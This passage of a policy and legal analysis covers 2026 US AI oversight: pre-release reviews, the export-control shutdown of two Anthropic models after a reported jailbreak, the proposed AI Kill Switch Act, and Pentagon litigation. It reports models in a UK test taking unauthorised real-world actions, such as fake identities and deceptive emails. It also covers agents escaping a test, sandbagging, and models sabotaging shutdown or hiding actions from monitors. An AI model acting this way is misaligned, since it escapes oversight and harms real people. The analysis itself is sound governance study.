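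The pressure has to come from the government's other powers, chiefly export controls, and perhaps from its purchasing decisions. A company could argue in court that a request backed by the threat of either is really an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, even though the commission had no power to ban books. That precedent would help only if the company had evidence of a threat and judges treated the release of a model as speech.

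A lawsuit could also have taken months, while OpenAI waited 13 days for its broad release. Suing could have soured relations with the officials who would review its next model too. A company in that position has good reason to agree even if it would eventually win in court, and once it agrees, there is no order for a judge to review.

The argument fits June and July well, but there is less evidence since then. On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold, which makes it more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by the company's own measure. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests and gave access first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch does not mention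 a federal review. Officials may have reviewed Astra smoothly and in private, or they may have asked for little. Altman had predicted in July that the next review would go more easily.

The White House also continued to publicly favour self-regulation. In late September six developers signed its "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which relies on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

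The arrangement also falls short of a normal licensing system in some respects. A normal licensing law sets out what applicants must prove, how long the decision may take and where they can appeal. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements. Only the government and the companies it has briefed know whether the August framework supplies them.

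This creates room for favouritism. If the leading American developers are only a few months apart, an official could change which one is ahead by clearing one company in two weeks and keeping a rival at the partner stage for three months. Conner imagines an administration that gives early access to its own party's national committee before an election but not to the other party's. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, but the secrecy would make it hard to detect.

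Large developers may not mind the arrangement much. Just Security suggests that they gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than they would from a general law, and that "trusted partner" status could help them keep competitors out. Smaller companies worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval.

### The government's case

Officials know things about cyberattacks that developers and universities can't. Intelligence agencies may have learned which flaws a foreign government is exploiting, or which power company already has intruders in its network. A model that is only slightly better at one kind of attack could be very dangerous if an enemy is preparing that attack. A company would miss this danger even if it tested its model honestly.

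Secrecy about the test is also reasonable. If a model is tested on breaking into a copy of a real hospital system through a flaw that the manufacturer has not yet repaired, publishing the question would tell attackers about the flaw. Developers could also use published questions to train a model to do badly on the test while keeping most of its hacking ability, and foreign agencies would learn which abilities the United States fears most.

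These reasons apply to the questions, the answers and perhaps the threshold, but much less to the procedure. An attacker would learn little from knowing how long a review may last, who signs the decision or what a trusted partner must do to qualify. Protect Democracy asks for that kind of information and expressly excludes the classified benchmarks from its request.

The government can fairly add that it had to act quickly. Congress had passed no law on frontier models when Mythos appeared, and the president could set up a voluntary review in two months. Conner, though critical, accepts that an administration may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant it a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

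### Security agencies and civilian testers

The NSA, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have different strengths as testers.

| | NSA, under the order | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Hacking, code-breaking, secret intelligence | AI measurement; unclassified security tests | AI evaluation, with a budget about eight times CAISI's |
| Independence | Part of the Pentagon, which also buys and uses AI | Part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI | Part of the government's science department; needs developers' cooperation |
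| Risks tested | Cyberattack | Cyberattack, chemical weapons and others | Cyberattack, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control and others |
| Openness | Classified benchmark; results go to developers "as appropriate" | Some published results, but fewer on safety in 2026 | Publishes findings, including some about its own failed precautions |

The NSA arguably has the most expertise in hacking, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it could use the abilities it is supposed to assess. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a common phone, the NSA could tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. In a national-security memorandum signed three days after the order, Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A month of exclusive access could therefore give the government early use of a model as well as time to test it. The order calls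 for rules on "use", but any such rules in the framework are not public.

The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal collection of details about unreleased models would also attract foreign spies. The framework's high-security storage seems to be a response to that danger, and the NSA can probably protect such details better than a small civilian office could.

CAISI can look at a wider range of dangers, and people without security clearances can check its unclassified work. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants AI governance in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". But a civilian agency isn't automatically open. The Congressional Research Service says the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. CAISI tested GPT-5.6, but the public still doesn't know what OpenAI changed.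 CAISI also isn't well insulated from politics, because its budget is small and the White House has informally asked for its staff to report there.

Britain's institute has been more forthcoming. Nolan reports that in the institute's July cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters. It published what had happened, acknowledged that its researchers didn't fully understand why the models had turned to real targets, and began building stronger network controls.

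A classified test could go wrong in the same way. OpenAI and two outside groups published detailed accounts of the summer's attack on Hugging Face within about six weeks, which let other developers learn which precautions had failed. Developers can't learn as much from the federal reviews. Protect Democracy points out that developers don't even know whether the government's framework tests for AI agents that escape their test environment.

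The NSA could run the classified cyber tests and pass its conclusions to a civilian tester, which would examine the other risks and publish what it safely could. But the August briefings described an arrangement in which officials from several agencies share the review, so no single body has to explain the result.

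## Can export controls serve as an emergency brake?

A review before release depends on the developer's cooperation and cannot deal with a fault found after people start using the model. In June 2026 the US government believed it had found such a fault in two of Anthropic's Claude models. Congress had never passed a law for switching off a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what Americans may send or show to foreigners.

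### Eighteen days

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use, with smaller AI systems called classifiers that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the treasury secretary, which set off a 24-hour scramble. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide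 either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it couldn't tell whether a user in Ohio was an American citizen, a permanent resident (whom the rule does not count as foreign) or a Brazilian student on a visa. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, finishing by midnight, according to the R Street Institute.

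On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under export controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

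### Two accounts of the fault

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. David Sacks made the government's case in more detail, saying that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused.

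In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic disputed how serious the fault was. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said this had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

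Anthropic later tested the claim on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the shutdown kept almost nothing from an attacker willing to use another model.

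Anthropic has a stake in these results, but it named the models, and the government has not responded with anything as specific. Still, officials had good reason to worry at first. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic ranks above those of all but the most skilled human experts. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if those safeguards were easy to get around, the danger could be great enough to justify intervention. An official who hears of a jailbreak on Thursday may not know by Friday whether it unlocks one harmless task or everything. That uncertainty justifies a fast order, but it doesn't necessarily justify keeping the order in place for 18 days.

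Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for joint research.

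Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the classifier or the promises persuaded him, so it is unclear whether the department used the controls to get a fault repaired or used a shutdown to obtain cooperation that no law let it demand.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

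The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exports include shipping a controlled machine or emailing a controlled blueprint abroad. The rules also cover some disclosures inside the United States, known as "deemed exports", which occur only when someone "releases" technology or source code. For example, if an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats the design as though it had gone to India.

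The US Commerce Department usually sets export restrictions through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence to export a named item. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

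Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the bureau had the power to restrict access to Fable 5 as an export. A Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

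The department could reply that access amounts to release because a user can distil a model by asking it a huge number of questions. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard essay counters by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering. Even then, the risk of distillation would justify limits on customers who send millions of questions, but it wouldn't justify banning a student from asking a single question.

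Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, based on the model's answers rather than the model itself. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items can include software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for someone in Moscow, the answer might be controlled technology, and the user would certainly have received it. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Also, until someone requests such an answer, there is only potential access to it.

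Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", but thinks a ban on all foreign users would require proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. If so, the legal question depends on the same disputed facts as the safety question. The ban's breadth is hard to defend in any case. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the order also applied to people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

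On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access to Fable 5 because it employs developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company argued no existing export classification covers a model hosted in the cloud. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The court never decided whether answering a prompt is an export, so the department can use that theory again.

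### How well it worked

The order stopped public use of both models within hours, faster than any court proceeding would have. If the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks described, that speed could have mattered a great deal.

But the order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality. If a company checked passports at signup, the same order would leave its model available to every American, including criminals, and would let American employees keep using and training it inside the company. Export controls are therefore a poor way to stop an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, since that danger doesn't depend on anyone's nationality.

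The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. A hosted model has one because it runs on servers that the developer can switch off. Once a model's weights are published, there is no such chokepoint, so a letter to the developer would come too late.

The procedure for issuing the order was much weaker than the power to issue it. Sacks says officials asked for a fix first, but Anthropic says it never received a proper explanation. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking when officials had first raised their concerns, what tests they had relied on, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

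At a House hearing in July covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the responsible undersecretary, denied that the department had acted on a phone call from Amazon and said it had evaluated the risk of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI did supply the evidence, it is odd that its researchers also praised the original safeguards, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

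Kessler also confirmed that no other agency had reviewed the decision, and said that none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but not necessarily "is informed" letters. The House members had argued more narrowly that the statute's provision on emerging technologies, one of the two Lutnick relied on, requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology for control. Kessler's answer about letters in general doesn't fully address that argument.

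Anthropic had no clear route of appeal. The 2018 statute exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies in court, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The order also had no end date, and a company losing customers every day will usually find it quicker to negotiate than to sue.

Much of the harm fell on users. According to Rasser, Legion told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. Glasswing partners had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws, so an order meant to prevent cyberattacks took a tool away from defenders for at least two weeks. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported a complaint by the British MP Al Carns that researchers, companies and hospitals had been testing a model that "got switched off by a foreign government". Christakis,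 in *The Anthropic episode*, cautions against reading the order as a deliberate strike at Europe. That is probably right, but a hospital that loses its software has the same problem whatever the motive. Rasser expects unpredictable shutdowns to push foreign customers toward cheaper Chinese models.

The order also gave the government leverage over other developers, which its defenders may count as a success. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer volunteer its model for testing. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the route in the June executive order. If officials also use an emergency power as a threat, it will affect companies that have done nothing dangerous, so it becomes more important to define when the power may be used.

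### Other emergency powers

Older statutes don't fill the gap. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly meant to boost production. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate materials and services, and collect information from industry. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the information power to make developers report on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. A president might use the act to reserve computing power for cyber defence, but would have to interpret it unusually broadly to switch off a commercial model.

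The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Sanctions on Russia imposed under the act already restrict some cloud services. A president could use the act to cut off a foreign laboratory that was distilling an American model, but couldn't easily use it to stop an American company from serving American customers or using its own model internally. The act also exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under the act, so judges may be wary of another ambitious use of it.

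### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill designed as an emergency brake. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would first require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no current law guarantees they can do this (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

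Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to respond to a "covered incident" in proportion to how serious and immediate it was. The bill lists four kinds: a model sabotages an order to shut it down; it hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system; its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage; or it pursues a goal that nobody intended. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, which investigators would need, and tell users how the order affects them. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

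A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsiders, and the bill sets no expiration date for it.

| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
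| Trigger | Officials see an unacceptable risk of foreign military use | A covered incident has happened | A credible, acute threat |
| Range of measures | Licence for all foreign access | From suspending one account to full shutdown | From a patch to an emergency order |
| Explanation | Private letter | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Written finding within 30 days |
| End date | None | None | Lapses if officials miss a deadline |
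| Challenge | Lawsuit on uncertain grounds | Petition, then a federal appeals court | Court review |

The bill would have been little use in either of the summer's emergencies. Researchers had found that people might misuse Fable 5, which isn't a covered incident, and nobody alleged that the model had disobeyed Anthropic or caused a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face looks closer to what the bill describes, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes "structured testing". Lawyers could argue that agents that break out of a test are no longer in one, but the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others.

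The revenue threshold also creates a gap for new models. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, Fable 5 would have had no qualifying revenue until 2027. A court might read the phrase to mean the whole Claude family, or the department could rewrite the definition by rule. But Congress could more easily fix the wording now.

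### Limits worth writing into law

Under Rasser's alternative, an independent agency would act earlier. It would have 72 hours to check a reported danger, and could then impose a temporary order while outside experts tested the claim. Three days is too short to evaluate a model from scratch, but the agency would already have results from a review before release and would need to check only the new claim. It might require a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and would reserve shutdowns for acute threats. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Fable 5 would have needed only a patch.

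Officials would still need a way to tell a narrow jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily someone can learn them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. The scale would be useful, but companies shouldn't be the only ones to set it, because they would benefit from a lenient one that kept their products on sale.

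Time limits would probably help most, because officials would have to produce evidence instead of leaving the company to prove its innocence. Disclosure matters nearly as much. The public learned what Lutnick's letter said because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later. The government could have announced that it had found a jailbreak, named the legal authority and stated the conditions for lifting the order without explaining how the jailbreak worked. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could also publish a general control based on technical measures, which would apply the same test to every developer.

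Congress is less suited than a judge to reviewing individual orders, which can mean deciding within days whether one jailbreak is dangerous. Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress can vote to end a declared emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 over the border wall. Some reformers want emergencies to end after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue them. That reform would not have applied to Lutnick's letter, which required no emergency declaration. Congress could usefully require its own approval for any order that lasts more than, say, 90 days, because by then the dispute is no longer about an emergency.

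Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends, but in late November it was still in committee. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce a similar bill. According to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), senators in both parties did not expect AI legislation to advance soon. Until a bill passes, the Commerce Department can send another letter like the one in June.

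## Who decides how armed forces may use AI?

When the June export order restricted who could use Anthropic's models, the company had already been arguing with the Pentagon for months over what the armed forces could use them for. The Pentagon buys frontier models instead of building them, so a supplier can write limits into the contract, and the department can buy elsewhere if it dislikes them. In early 2026 the department went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a designation finds that a supplier's product endangers government systems and lets agencies exclude it.

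### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it by itself.

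For a long time the Pentagon did not seem to object to either limit. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar "any lawful use" wording for every department contract for AI services.

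Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that AI made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

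Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

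The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this meant that a company making army boots could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

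Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. Yet on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under one of them. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on nearly all its claims.

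Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The company had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed them anyway. Lin pointed to Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and to Michael's memorandum, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

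The government answered that the real cause was that Anthropic had refused the contract term. But it had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have protected the company.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by penalising it without first telling it of the alleged risk or giving it a chance to reply. A reply could have addressed Michael's fear that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government later dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

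The statute before Lin, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin thought it was aimed at hidden attacks and did not cover open disagreement about a contract. The statute also requires officials to consider milder measures, which they had not seriously done. Department rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

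Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a panel voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. This law, from 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt or deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that none of this requires bad intent. What matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage that CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

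On that reading, the Pentagon had enough evidence. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and a dispute over an overseas operation had left officials unsure whether it would do what they needed. Lin gave similar facts little weight. In her account, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix them. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive had asked a question, but Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection.

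Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that the majority rejected the free-speech claim because of the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon kept hiring it. The talks continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January on AI weapons and surveillance. The department acted only after Anthropic finally refused the term. The majority thought the department had satisfied due process by promptly notifying Anthropic and then letting it contest the decision.

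Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", so the law did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on its contract. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. Because she found the exclusion unauthorised, she did not decide the free-speech question.

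The words "any person" support the majority's reading, because Congress had written "adversary" in the older law and chose a broader term in 2018. But Henderson's reading fits the verbs better. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that it covers similar conduct. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, which almost any company does when it maintains its own software.

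### How both rulings can stand

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Actions under review | The § 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on commerce | The § 4713 exclusion |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The Pentagon responded to a refused contract term |
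| Due process | Notice had to come first | Prompt notice and a later chance to reply were enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon |

The two courts ruled on different government actions, and neither has authority over the other. Together, their rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but don't let Hegseth forbid contractors to use Claude for unrelated business. The government's lawyers conceded that he had no legal basis for that order.

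The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because both courts were asking why the same officials acted in the same week. The findings may differ partly because the penalties differed in breadth. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not easily why the Treasury or the housing finance regulator had to stop as well. Just Security makes a similar distinction, arguing that courts have strong reasons to defer to a military judgement that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but much weaker ones if officials use the designation to punish advocacy.

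On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the full D.C. Circuit instead of a three-judge panel. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court doesn't have to rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

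The judges' caution about wartime decisions could still help the Pentagon. In April, the panel refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. All three judges, including Henderson, joined that order.

### Should a supplier set limits on war?

Even a final ruling would settle only what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. Whether a supplier ought to have limits at all is a separate matter. The government's argument has four steps:

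1. Officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself.
3. The law already forbids the abuses that people fear.
4. The Pentagon should therefore insist on "any lawful use" and exclude suppliers that refuse.

Almost everyone, including Amodei, accepts that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", as he wrote. But that doesn't mean whatever the defence secretary wants has democratic approval. Hegseth adopted the "any lawful use" rule in a memorandum, and Congress never voted on it.

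How much the second step matters depends on how easily the Pentagon can replace the supplier. A limit on one model is an inconvenience if three similar models run on its classified network, but if there is only one and replacing it takes six months, the supplier's limits are in practice the Pentagon's limits for that time. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses the operational uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

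One detail from the negotiations supports the Pentagon. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin rightly treated this as an offer to be flexible, but it would have been a terrible procedure, because an officer with four minutes to stop a swarm of drones can't spend them explaining the situation to a supplier.

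Outside such a call, however, Anthropic's usage policy was only a contractual promise, which is weaker than a veto. The company could not switch off an installed model or see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would usually have learned of a breach from the news, if at all. A model trained to refuse a task may refuse it regardless of the contract, but the Pentagon can look for such refusals when it tests a model. The designation removed only one supplier, but Trump's June memorandum on military AI guards against interference by any of them.

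Anthropic's own argument begins with the claim that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A manufacturer that knows its brakes fail in the cold is entitled to say so and to refuse to sell them for use in the Arctic, and the same reasoning applies here. Anthropic has an advantage in judging Claude's reliability because it knows how Claude was trained and where it tends to fail. But the claim depends on what Claude can do now. If tests showed in two years that a newer model made fewer deadly mistakes than soldiers do, this reason for the limit would disappear, though there might be moral reasons to keep it.

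Anthropic's objection to surveillance is different, because it fears that Claude would do the job well. This is a political judgement about what a government should be able to do to its citizens. The judgement may be right, but nobody elected Anthropic to make it. Another supplier could, just as sincerely, refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally. Companies can also easily withdraw limits they set themselves. Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped its earlier promise to pause, carries the same date as Amodei's meeting with Hegseth. The two events may be unrelated, but Anthropic could drop its limits on government use of Claude in the same way.

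The right to decline is the soundest part of Anthropic's case. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and hired a competitor, and Lawfare argues that ordinary procurement law already allowed it to do so. The government replies that ending its own contract would not stop other contractors from building Claude into what they sell to the government. This is a real problem, but Lin noted that existing rules provide ways to handle subcontractors and that Michael's memorandum never mentioned the problem.

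Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity, so the dispute was not simply between soldiers and technologists.

### Is "lawful" a sufficient limit?

The third step in the government's argument is the weakest. During the dispute, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The law on both subjects is less clear than that.

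The main American rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but most such weapons need realistic testing, as well as approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

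The directive sets serious controls, but the department wrote it and can rewrite it. The laws of war still apply, so attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause excessive civilian harm. Those laws don't specify how much of that judgement a person must make. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions. That could describe an officer who studies one target for an hour, or one who approves a hundred targets in that time.

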